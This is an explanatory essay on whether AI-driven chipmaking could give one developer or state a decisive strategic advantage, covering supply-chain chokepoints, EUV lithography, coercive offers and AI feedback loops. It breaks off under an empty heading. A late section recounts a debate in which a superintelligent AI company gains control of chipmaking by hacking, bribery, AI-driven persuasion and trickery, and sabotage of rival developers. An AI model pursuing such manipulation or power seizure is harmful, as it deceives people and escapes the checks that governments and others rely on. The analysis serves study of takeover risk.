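# Decisive strategic advantage through AI-driven chipmaking, and the case against coercive offers

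## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what have chips to do with it?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other sources of power large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about what might happen if machines became more intelligent than humans. Since about 2024, people have used the idea in arguments about national policy, especially about the rivalry between the United States and China.

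In one version of the idea, the advantage comes from computer chips. The company with the most capable AI, or the state behind it, might use that AI to design better chips or build better machines for making them. Those chips would let it run more AI, and more powerful AI. The leader might eventually get far enough ahead to offer its rivals terms they would have little choice but to accept. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed roughly this kind of deal in 2024. Someone could believe such a lead is possible and still think that making the offer would be a mistake.

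Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be enough today. Domination may also take much more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any attack that others could mount now or later. A state with enough nuclear weapons can ruin a rival, but that does not let it run the rival's affairs, and a nuclear-armed rival can ruin it in return.

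A market lead is much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage. Nvidia, an American chip designer, had an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market around 2024, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. (The estimate excludes Google, which designs its own chips and rents them out instead of selling them.) That share gives Nvidia power over prices and delivery dates, but its customers can still design their own chips, as Google did, and the US government can restrict where it sells.

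Ordinary military superiority isn't enough for a decisive strategic advantage either. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the United States was by every measure the stronger side and, in Mateusz's judgement, failed abjectly. Iraq is the weakest example, since the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein, though controlling what came next proved much harder. Mateusz's more extreme example is the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have stone-age tools and have met every attempt at contact with violence. Mateusz concedes that outsiders have little to gain there, and this is probably the main reason the islanders have been able to keep them away.

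People who want the United States to race for such an advantage seldom use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's idea, which is debatable, because a country could have robust superiority and still have to bargain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its adversaries, stays closer to Bostrom and describes the danger as a state able to "trample" the others at will. There is a wide middle ground between a market lead and that extreme, where the leader could win a war with heavy losses, or get its way in most negotiations, but could not dictate terms. A chip lead in that middle ground could still let the leader badly hurt a rival that refused its demands.

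### Why compute matters

Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI. How much a developer has depends on the number and quality of its chips. The developer uses compute first for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well, and then for inference, in which the finished model does its work. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more inference compute lets the developer run more copies or let each copy work for longer. Once AI can do the work of engineers and scientists, a developer's stock of chips determines the size of its AI workforce.

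Grunewald and Phenicie write that OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly on 25,000 better ones. OpenAI then planned a cluster of 400,000 chips that were better still. Grunewald and Phenicie also cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which attributed about 40 percent of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27 percent to faster chips and 33 percent to longer training runs. About two thirds of the growth therefore came from the quantity and quality of chips, both of which a dominant chipmaker would control.

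### From design file to data centre

Nvidia's engineers designed the H100, the company's most advanced AI chip in 2024, by turning a set of requirements into a model of the circuit's logic and then using specialised software to turn that model into a physical layout. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, lead the market for this software. Designing a cutting-edge chip takes a year or longer, and engineers work from the start to the specifications of one factory's process, so a designer cannot simply take a finished file to another manufacturer.

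The factory, or fab, belongs to TSMC of Taiwan, the dominant manufacturer of advanced chips for other companies. Its raw material is the wafer, a disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. The fab lays down a thin film of material on the wafer, prints a pattern on it by lithography, etches away what the pattern leaves exposed, then repeats this for each new film. Between these steps, it implants other elements to change how the silicon conducts, and polishes the surface flat. It builds the transistors first, then the metal wiring that connects them. The process has hundreds of steps, and a flaw in any of them can spoil a chip, so chipmakers closely watch their yield, the share of chips without defects.

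An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, because a processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. This memory consists of chips stacked vertically, with connections running through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix has been the leading supplier for AI. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base that carries signals between them, in a process called CoWoS. Manufacturers put the finished package on a circuit board, the boards into servers, and the servers into racks for data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud data centres.

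Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that whoever controls one can cut others off. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, explain the political weight of such stages by treating an asset's strategic level as the product of three factors: its importance, how far companies and armed services acting alone would neglect its wider costs and benefits, and how far those costs and benefits fall on one nation at another's expense. Because the factors multiply, a vital good that anyone can buy anywhere scores low. One way an asset can score high is through dependency, when its supply can be cut off and it has few substitutes. Their historical example is nitrate, an ingredient of explosives, which the British blockade stopped Germany from importing from Chile during the First World War. They list integrated circuits as a case from 1980 to the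 present.

By that test the data centre is the weakest chokepoint, since many companies and governments can build one if they have the chips and the electricity. Design software, advanced fabrication, memory and packaging are stronger, and lithography is the strongest. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, a brief from around 2020 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, named lithography as the primary chokepoint for China and the equipment for depositing, etching and inspecting materials as secondary ones. It also predicted that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade.

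Six years later, that forecast looks less secure for older machines than for the newest. In July 2026, *China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that China had begun making its own immersion machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) type. Analysts interviewed for *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) did not think this endangered ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the business. ASML is still the only commercial supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. China also advertises progress on EUV, but *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that it was still far behind in October 2026.

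### How an EUV machine prints a pattern

A lithography machine projects a chip's pattern onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. It shines light onto a mask, a plate that holds the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, as ASML's *Lithography principles* describes. The light changes the coating so that a chemical bath can dissolve part of it, leaving a stencil for the etching step.

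How fine the pattern can be depends on a formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × wavelength ÷ NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k₁ represents the rest of the process and has a physical lower limit of 0.25 for a single exposure. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and can print features as small as 38 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33 and a k₁ of about 0.32, the formula gives 13 nanometres, the same resolution that ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives for its standard EUV machines. Raising the NA to 0.55 reduces this to 8 nanometres. These newer "High NA" machines have just entered commercial production, and Intel is using them for some layers of a processor that it now ships to customers, according to ASML's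 *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026).

Making the light is the hard part. ASML's *Light and lasers* gives the sequence:

1. A generator shoots out droplets of molten tin, about 25 thousandths of a millimetre across, at 70 metres per second.
2. A weak laser pulse strikes each droplet and flattens it into a pancake.
3. A stronger pulse vaporises the pancake into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons, and the plasma gives off EUV light.

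All this happens 50,000 times a second. A curved mirror gathers the light and directs it into the rest of the machine. The mirror is shaped like the inside of a headlight, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*.

Nearly every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air. The light therefore has to travel through a near-vacuum, as IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains, and the machine has to use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the mask is a mirror. Zeiss, a German optics company, makes the machine's mirrors, each with more than 100 layers of material and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. If one were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be a millimetre tall, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

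ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing this technology. A current machine costs roughly $180 million and can process 195 wafers an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A rival that wanted to copy it would need the light source, mirrors and moving stages to work together at that pace day after day, which is much harder than building a laboratory prototype that prints a few wafers.

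### Three different kinds of power

A lead in chips can take more than one form. A lead in chip design gives the leader more computation from each wafer and each watt. This strengthens the leader's AI without taking anything from anyone else, and a rival can make up part of the difference by using a larger number of worse chips. The leader also depends on whoever runs the fab, as Nvidia does because it owns no fab that could make an H100.

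A lead in lithography gives its holder power over what others can build later. This power takes effect slowly, because fabs can keep using the machines they already own after the maker stops selling new ones. Withholding parts and service can shorten the delay. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress in November 2026, would ban the sale of all immersion machines to China, and the Senate's version would also end their servicing. In *Lithography War*, the pseudonymous commentator @lithos_graphein (2026) puts the number of affected machines at about 350.

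Whoever controls chip output decides who gets chips this month. Authority over the territory where the fabs stand may be enough to gain that control, even without having invented anything. Cutting off a buyer has a quick but incomplete effect, since the buyer keeps the chips it already has until they wear out or become outdated. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, describes control over such bottlenecks as a structural power that does not come directly from military superiority, and this holds for both states and companies.

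These powers are now split between countries, with design mainly in the United States, EUV lithography in the Netherlands, and advanced fabrication mainly in Taiwan. CSET's proposal for export controls therefore needed the Netherlands and Japan to act with the United States. An American leader that wanted to use chips to set terms for the world would need its allies to cooperate, or its AI to invent a way to do without them.

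### When is an offer impossible to refuse?

Philosophers have argued for decades about when a proposal leaves its recipient no real choice, mostly in response to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, threats and offers share the logical form "I will do this if, and only if, you do that". A robber who demands "your money or your life" is making a threat, while a drug company that charges for a lifesaving drug may be making an offer. Nozick separated the cases by a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not.

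Suppose a supplier sends a buyer 10,000 AI chips a month, and the buyer has no other source. The supplier now wants to put inspectors in the buyer's data centres, which the buyer would dislike. The supplier could propose any of the following.

| Proposal | Chips if the buyer agrees | Chips if the buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Threat | 10,000 | 0 |
| Throffer | 15,000 | 0 |

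A "throffer" is a proposal that combines a threat with an offer. Agreeing to it leaves the recipient better off than the baseline, and refusing leaves it worse off. The philosopher Hillel Steiner coined the word in *Individual Liberty* (1975), thinking of the line in *The Godfather* about an offer a man can't refuse. On Steiner's account, the pressure depends only on how much better the recipient considers one outcome than the other, so a generous enough offer can exert as much pressure as a threat. In practice, the threat adds more pressure in a case like this one, because losing its only 10,000 chips would probably hurt the buyer more than gaining another 10,000 would please it.

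All this assumes that everyone agrees on the baseline, but they will not agree on one for chips. Nozick imagined an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he says. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick chose the moral baseline because the slave would prefer it. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard later treatment, asks whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, which often comes down to whether the proposer would violate the recipient's rights. A supplier can use that test to argue that nobody owes a rival state advanced chips, so withholding them violates no right and the proposal is only an offer, however hard it is to turn down.

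The buyer can answer with David Zimmerman's account of coercive offers. Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island, after making sure that nobody there can build a boat. The wage improves on the person's present state, but the offer is coercive because the right comparison is with the life the person could have had without the employer's interference. Suppose the chip supplier had earlier blocked the buyer from importing lithography machines that would now let it make 20,000 chips a month by itself. Then even the 15,000 in the table falls short of the proper baseline. On Joel Feinberg's broader view, as Kiener summarises it in *Coercion*, an offer can coerce whenever the recipient must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, whether or not the proposer caused that situation.

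In the case of chips and AI, a coercive offer is a proposal that the other side accepts because the leader has made refusal intolerable, even if acceptance also brings benefits. This definition follows Zimmerman in making the leader responsible for the bad alternative, and Feinberg in requiring that the alternative be truly bad. It leaves open whether making such an offer is wrong, since police officers coerce people legitimately and a leader might argue that it does too.

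In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) drew a different distinction, based on the proposer's own interests. In a threat, a party says it will do something that it would plainly prefer not to do if the moment came. The threat works only if the party has somehow bound itself to go through with it. If the party would want to carry out the act anyway, Schelling suggested calling the statement a "warning". The party is then telling the other side something true, and the only difficulty is getting them to believe it.

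In an ordinary market, cutting off the buyer would cost the supplier a month's sales, so the buyer may doubt the threat unless, say, a law forbids the supplier to go on selling. When chips are scarce, a cutoff costs the supplier almost nothing because another customer is waiting. ASML is already in that position with its EUV machines. *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly* (Sirois, 2026) reports that ASML has told investors it has sold all of them through 2028. A supplier that also led in AI might want every chip for its own models, and its talk of a cutoff would then be a warning about something it already wanted to do. The buyer would have good reason to believe the warning, and equally good reason to doubt that a supplier that would rather keep its chips would go on sending them once the buyer had let inspectors in.

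## How could an AI developer gain control of chipmaking?

Today's AI developers depend on other companies' fabs and lithography machines. To control chipmaking, a developer would have to use better AI to make better or more plentiful chips, use those chips to improve its AI, and keep doing this faster than anyone else. Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies how the world might prepare for advanced AI, divide this process into three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better ways to train and run AI on existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design of chips and the methods for making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more fabs and more machines. The loops run at very different speeds because a developer can put new software on its chips almost at once, while new chips take longer to manufacture and new fabs take even longer to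 build.

### Better software on the same chips

An intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly by doing AI research, could begin without new chips. Suppose a developer's AI researchers find a way to run the same model with half the computation. The developer can then run twice as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. But the next improvement will probably be harder to find, so more researchers don't guarantee faster progress.

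The outcome depends on a number usually written as r, which is how many times the efficiency of the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If the stock of chips stays fixed and AI does all the research, then

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

The next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and this is divided by 2 because twice as many researchers are now working. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes about eight and a half, the third takes six, and progress keeps speeding up until something else stops it. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months. If r is one half, the doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months, so progress slows and the explosion dies out.

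This simple version leaves out experiments. Testing a new training method means training models with it, which requires chips, and doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the number of chips available. If the researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips, the acceleration fades. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* argues that the case for an acceleration is more robust than most people realise, but it assumes that AI will become able to do the work and does not try to predict when.

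In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that once AI contributed as much research as people do, its contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year if present trends continued. To get this figure, they multiply the yearly growth in computing hardware available for running models (about 2.5-fold) by the yearly growth in the work that models do with a given amount of computation (about tenfold).

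Much of this forecast depends on chips. The tenfold trend follows the growth in training, where developers use about 4.5 times as much computation each year and better algorithms make that computation three times as effective. If the supply of chips stopped growing, only the threefold gain from algorithms would remain, at least until AI researchers sped it up. A developer in the middle of an intelligence explosion would therefore still badly want more chips.

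AI already does some of this work. Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that researchers at the frontier AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Google has published figures for AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) explain how it works in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The user supplies a working program and a test that scores it. The agent then writes altered versions, the user's computers run and score them, and the scores guide the next round.

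AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide compute, according to Google DeepMind (2025). For a company with a million chips, that is like gaining 7,000 more. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reported that AlphaEvolve also made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, but this shortened the whole training run by only 1 percent. The calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. Gains of this size would not start an explosion by themselves, though they come from a single tool and are now more than a year old.

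### Better chip designs

A developer can benefit from a better chip design without building a fab. Chip design suits AI because engineers can simulate a circuit before anyone makes it, and a simulation can supply the kind of automatic score that AlphaEvolve needs.

Google has used an AI agent, AlphaEvolve, to help design the TPU, Google's own AI chip. The agent found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google's designers checked that the circuit still worked without them. By May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the agent a regular tool for TPU design and reported that one of its circuits had gone into the silicon of the next generation. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, described that circuit as an example of TPUs helping to design their successors. The agent also took two days to find better rules for what a chip's fast memory should keep or discard, which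 had previously taken people months.

Google does not say how much faster or cheaper the resulting chips are, which is what matters for the feedback loop. Other companies give even less detail. Infineon, a German chipmaker that has only begun experimenting with AlphaEvolve, calls its first experiments "very positive" and sees potential at several stages of design. *Silicon is starting to design silicon* (Shilov, 2026) gives OpenAI's Jalapeño chip and the design software that the whole industry buys as examples of AI's use in chipmaking.

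Chips designed by AI would still have to be manufactured. In *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, the chip analysts Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025) give a timetable for a startup that hopes to move much faster than the industry does now. They allow a year for customers to design a chip and hand it to the fab, and another year for the fab to reach volume production. If AI cut the design year to a week, the cycle from design to volume production would still take about a year. AI that only designed chips could therefore roughly double the speed of this cycle. To go faster, the developer would have to change what happens inside the fab. A developer whose AI only designed chips would also still need TSMC or some other manufacturer to accept its orders.

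### Better machines and processes

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research more in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation than in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Lithography research involves both. Researchers can simulate how light will pass through a machine's optics, but they have to do slower work in the fab, printing wafers to find out whether a new coating leaves defects or whether the mirrors stay accurate after a month of heat.

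ASML (2026) has described how it uses AI in both kinds of work, some of it with Mistral, a French AI developer. Its oldest use, which goes back more than a decade, is in preparing masks. Printing distorts a chip's pattern, so engineers alter the pattern on the mask to cancel the distortion, and AI speeds up the calculation. In January 2026, ASML and a customer finished early validation of a generative AI tool for this job. ASML also uses AI to find good settings for the EUV light source, a task engineers otherwise do partly by trial and error. In early tests at one customer, this increased the power of the light at the wafer. More light shortens exposures, so the same machine can process more wafers an hour.

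ASML says that in early pilots, AI identified certain machine faults more than 70 percent faster than before and as accurately as engineers. Downtime will fall by less than that, because someone still has to fix the faults, but even a small reduction is valuable when fabs can't buy enough machines. ASML also says its engineers have used AI to explore more than 12,000 component designs, but that figure doesn't show how many ended up in a machine.

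So far, all of this has made ASML stronger. It has the machines, the service records, the test equipment and the engineers who can tell a good suggestion from a bad one, and it gets its AI from a developer well behind the American leaders. A leading developer could offer much better AI, but it would be bargaining with a company that already had some.

### Substrate, a newcomer with its own machine

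Substrate, a startup in San Francisco, is testing whether a company can do without ASML. It came out of secrecy in October 2025 with a lithography machine that uses a particle accelerator to produce X-rays. Bloomberg's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) gave it "long odds". Substrate had raised $100 million at a valuation of $1 billion. Hutcheson (2025), in *Substrate X-Ray Lithography*, noted that this valuation was about one two-thousandth of the combined value of ASML and TSMC, and that the company had no product for sale.

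Substrate plans to run its machines in its own fabs rather than sell them, and to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to less than $10,000 by the end of the decade (van Gerven, 2025, *US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC*). This makes it more relevant to an AI leader than another equipment supplier would be. ASML sells to every leading chipmaker that governments allow it to serve. If a company like Substrate succeeded and an AI developer owned it, the developer would have a private source of advanced chips and no obligation to share the machines.

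Researchers at MIT made working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. The industry lost interest because lithography with longer wavelengths kept improving, and because X-rays are awkward to work with. Almost nothing bends or reflects them, and a bright, steady source usually requires a huge accelerator.

Patel and colleagues examined Substrate's claims one at a time. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, but they write that the analysts who did the technical assessment had no access to Substrate's confidential information. Substrate's images show lines 12 nanometres wide, printed in one exposure, which puts the machine in the same class as ASML's High NA models.

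| | Substrate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment between layers | 1.6 nanometres or less | About 0.9 on ASML's latest EUV machines |
| Variation in feature width across a wafer | 0.25 nanometres | 0.7 on a current ASML machine |
| Cost of one machine | Roughly $40 million | About $400 million for High NA |
| Saving on a leading-edge wafer | 50 percent | 25 percent in Patel and colleagues' model |

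The alignment isn't yet good enough for the most critical layers of an advanced chip, which need accuracy closer to 1 nanometre. The reported variation is smaller than chipmakers can usually measure. The 25 percent saving is for a somewhat older process and rests on the most favourable assumptions. It would still be a large commercial advantage, but far less than a tenfold cut in price. Most of the remaining reduction would have to come from the many steps other than lithography, which Substrate also wants to redesign.

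Some of the obstacles come from physics. The energy of a photon, or particle of light, is inversely proportional to its wavelength, so an EUV photon at 13.5 nanometres carries about 92 electronvolts, while one at 6.5 nanometres carries about 190. At the shorter wavelength, the same total energy therefore delivers only about half as many photons to the wafer. Photons land at random, and the relative variation in their number is proportional to one over the square root of that number, so it rises by about 44 percent. A contact may fail to print where too few photons land. Each photon also knocks loose electrons that wander through the coating and blur the pattern, and X-rays can damage transistors already on the wafer. Better AI might find coatings or exposure patterns that reduce these problems, but somebody would have to test them on real wafers.

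Substrate has printed wafers with the help of US national laboratories, and outside contacts told Patel and colleagues that its machine was real. Patel and colleagues think the machine took two or three years to develop. In their best case, Substrate needs two more years before customers can start designing chips for its process, and it reaches volume production around the end of the decade. Substrate aims to have customers' finished designs ready for manufacture as soon as 2028.

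The news from Substrate in 2026 has been about simulation. It used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software run several times faster, which lets it simulate larger pieces of a chip. James Proud, its chief executive, said in July that this showed the potential of AI models "to design their future selves, all the way down to the atoms" (quoted in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius's product announcement). Faster simulations can help Substrate choose which experiments to run, but they don't show that it can print thousands of good wafers a week.

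Another American startup, xLight, is developing a free-electron laser, a kind of accelerator that would stand outside the fab and supply EUV light to as many as 20 machines. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, chairs the company, which was raising $350 million in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. Dina presents this as an attempt to break ASML's monopoly, but Patel and colleagues describe a business that would sell through ASML and replace only the light source in ASML's machines. Under that plan, a working laser would give its owner some control over the supply of EUV machines, while ASML would stay in place and have better machines to sell.

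ASML's history suggests that an invention alone may not give an AI developer control of chipmaking. American national laboratories and a consortium called EUV LLC developed much of the basic technology for EUV, but no American company ended up making the machines. ASML obtained the licences, partly by buying an American company, and then spent about two decades turning the technology into something that fabs could use.

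### More fabs and more machines

The chip production loop is the slowest to start, but it leads most directly to control. A developer that could build and equip its own fabs would no longer have to negotiate for a share of anyone else's output. It would need buildings, electricity, very pure materials, thousands of precise components, and people or robots to assemble them.

*The industrial explosion* describes how AI might speed this up. At first, AI would direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work. With present physical technology and AI doing all the thinking, the robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves about once a year. Nanotechnology, with machines small enough to assemble things from tiny parts, might come much later. Using data on American industry, Binder similarly estimates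 that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Doubling every year would multiply output about a thousandfold in a decade. But that rate is an average for a whole economy, most of which is much easier to copy than an EUV machine. Chipmaking could grow more slowly than average for years if one component, such as a mirror, took longer to make than everything else. It could also grow faster than average if the robots' owners gave it priority, as they probably would while chips were scarce.

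Building the robots would take time. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that robot output doubles about every three years on average and can't rise much faster until new factories open. Most components are in sufficient supply, but a shortage of precision gears, which turn a motor's fast spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint, currently limits the world to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. That is some 30 times current output, which implies that companies now make only around 17,000 a year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

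One startup hopes to shorten fab construction. Fab2, which the chip designer Jim Keller co-founded under the name Atomic Semi, is building a factory to mass-produce small fabs (James, July 2026, *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs*). If fabs were mass-produced, an AI developer could order more of them without starting a huge construction project each time. But to make the most advanced AI chips, a small fab would need lithography as fine as a large fab's, which the developer would still have to get from ASML or a company like Substrate.

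### Could a company with superintelligence get around ASML?

In an online exchange in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Tom Davidson of Forethought debated whether a country or company with a six-month lead in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. Kokotajlo was lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain gets ahead of everyone else in AI. He and Davidson assumed that OpenBrain had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work, and that nobody else had it yet.

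Davidson raised ASML as an obstacle. OpenBrain could expand faster if it used the knowledge, skills and machines of existing companies, but those companies might demand a large part of the profits in return. If OpenBrain's AI and ASML's engineers together designed a much better EUV machine, it isn't obvious which company would get most of the money. ASML could refuse a bad deal, wait six months for the second-best AI developer to catch up, and work with that developer instead. If OpenBrain tried to build its own machines without ASML, ASML could immediately partner with the second-best developer and help it close some of the gap.

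Kokotajlo thought that superintelligent AI would find a way around this. OpenBrain could hack into ASML and steal its data, or buy the company in a hostile takeover. It could bribe employees or even board members to change sides, and its AI would be extraordinarily good at lobbying, persuasion and trickery. If all that failed, it could pay ASML's suppliers enormous sums to work for OpenBrain, and build its own machines in less than six months. He also argued that ASML was about the strongest example Davidson could have picked, because robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing come from many companies, which would find it much harder to hold out together.

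Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the trickiest cases for OpenBrain, but he expected many other parts of the chip supply chain to have monopolies nearly as strong, on the level of TSMC's. He doubted that hacking would work, because these companies know that others want their secrets. They keep important data on machines with no internet connection, and much of the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Going to ASML's suppliers would also be slow, because its factories contain many years of their output, and even a far more efficient newcomer would need months to reproduce the factories. He thought OpenBrain would do better to sell ASML access to its AI or acquire the company.

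Davidson's answer on secrecy is good against hacking but weaker against bribery, because engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them. However, an EUV machine combines the work of so many specialists, at ASML and at suppliers such as Zeiss, that OpenBrain would have to recruit whole teams, and ASML would notice. A takeover of ASML would be just as visible, and governments that already control exports of these machines would probably want a say in who owned the company.

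Kokotajlo's plan to pay the suppliers has a different weakness. They probably have little spare capacity, because ASML has already sold its EUV machines for years ahead. OpenBrain could divert mirrors from ASML at once by offering a higher price, but producing more mirrors takes longer. The plan might still appeal to OpenBrain, because ASML couldn't use the diverted parts to make machines for anyone else.

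Kokotajlo estimated the delay at less than six months and Davidson at many months. These estimates are fairly close, and the difference matters only because OpenBrain's whole lead is about as long as these delays. Substrate's schedule gives a rough check on the estimates. SemiAnalysis was working with Substrate by 2022, and Substrate hopes for its first customers' finished designs in 2028, so the project will have taken at least six years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the normal speed, Substrate's six years would become a little over seven months, though work that depends on experiments would probably take longer. Elsewhere in the exchange, Kokotajlo supposed that everything might go 100 times faster, which would reduce six years to about three weeks.

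He also described a way for OpenBrain to make ASML irrelevant. Its AI might work out the theory of nanotechnology in the data centre, run as few experiments as possible in thousands of hired laboratories, and be building microscopic machines within three months. Kokotajlo put the chance of this at more than 5 percent but less than half, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5 percent. On either estimate, OpenBrain might well have to get its chips in more ordinary ways.

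Davidson finished with a list of the points on which he thought the disagreement turned:

- How far AI would improve through better software alone.
- How fast physical production would be growing by the time those software gains ran out, which depends partly on how hard it is to build robots that build more robots.
- How long OpenBrain would be the only company with superintelligence. It might stay ahead indefinitely if it was willing to sabotage its rivals.
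- Whether OpenBrain could keep nearly all the gains from trading with companies such as ASML. This depends on how persuasive its AI was, and on whether the AI could rediscover those companies' secrets with far fewer experiments.

He called sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument, because it would take away ASML's option of waiting for another developer. A bargaining example shows how much that option is worth. Suppose a new machine that OpenBrain and ASML develop together would earn $100 billion. If they can't agree, ASML can earn $40 billion by waiting for the second developer, and OpenBrain can earn $30 billion by building a worse machine later. Together they would therefore earn $30 billion more by agreeing. If they split that gain equally, ASML gets $55 billion and OpenBrain gets $45 billion.

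If OpenBrain has sabotaged the second developer, ASML earns nothing by waiting, and the same rule gives ASML $35 billion and OpenBrain $65 billion. If OpenBrain has also learned to copy the machine so quickly that it could earn $80 billion alone, ASML's share falls to $10 billion. OpenBrain could then dictate most of the terms, including who else could buy the machines, even though ASML still owned every factory and patent.

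## How do the limits of chipmaking constrain such a lead?

Even if a developer could dictate terms to ASML, how much computation it got would depend on how small the features on its chips could be, how much energy each operation took, how large a single chip could be, and how many chips the world's factories could make in a year. The first three limit how much better the developer's chips could be than everyone else's. Factory output limits how many chips it could have, and is probably the tighter constraint for the rest of this decade.

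### How small the features can get

Shrinking a chip's features in both directions from the 13 nanometres of a standard EUV machine to the 8 nanometres of a High NA machine would fit about 2.6 times as many transistors in the same area. That is roughly the largest density gain a leader could get from being the only one with High NA machines.

Under the Rayleigh criterion, no EUV machine can print features smaller than about 3.4 nanometres in a single exposure, because the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in a vacuum and k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. Features that small would allow about 15 times the density of today's standard machines, but real machines will stop well short of this limit, because an aperture of 1 would mean focusing light that arrived almost parallel to the wafer. A fab can print smaller features by printing a layer in several passes, or by using shorter wavelengths, as Substrate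 hopes to. But atoms in silicon are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a line 3 nanometres wide is only a dozen or so atoms across, and electrons leak through barriers much thinner than that.

Process names such as "3 nanometre" are labels for generations of technology, not measurements of any of these sizes. The closest wires on one of TSMC's 3-nanometre chips are more than 20 nanometres apart, centre to centre.

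New lithography machines don't immediately make chips as dense as they eventually could. According to ASML, Intel can now print certain layers of its newest processors on either High NA or standard EUV machines, with matching yields. If both machines can print those layers, High NA may be saving Intel some steps, but it isn't yet making the chips denser.

### How much energy each operation needs

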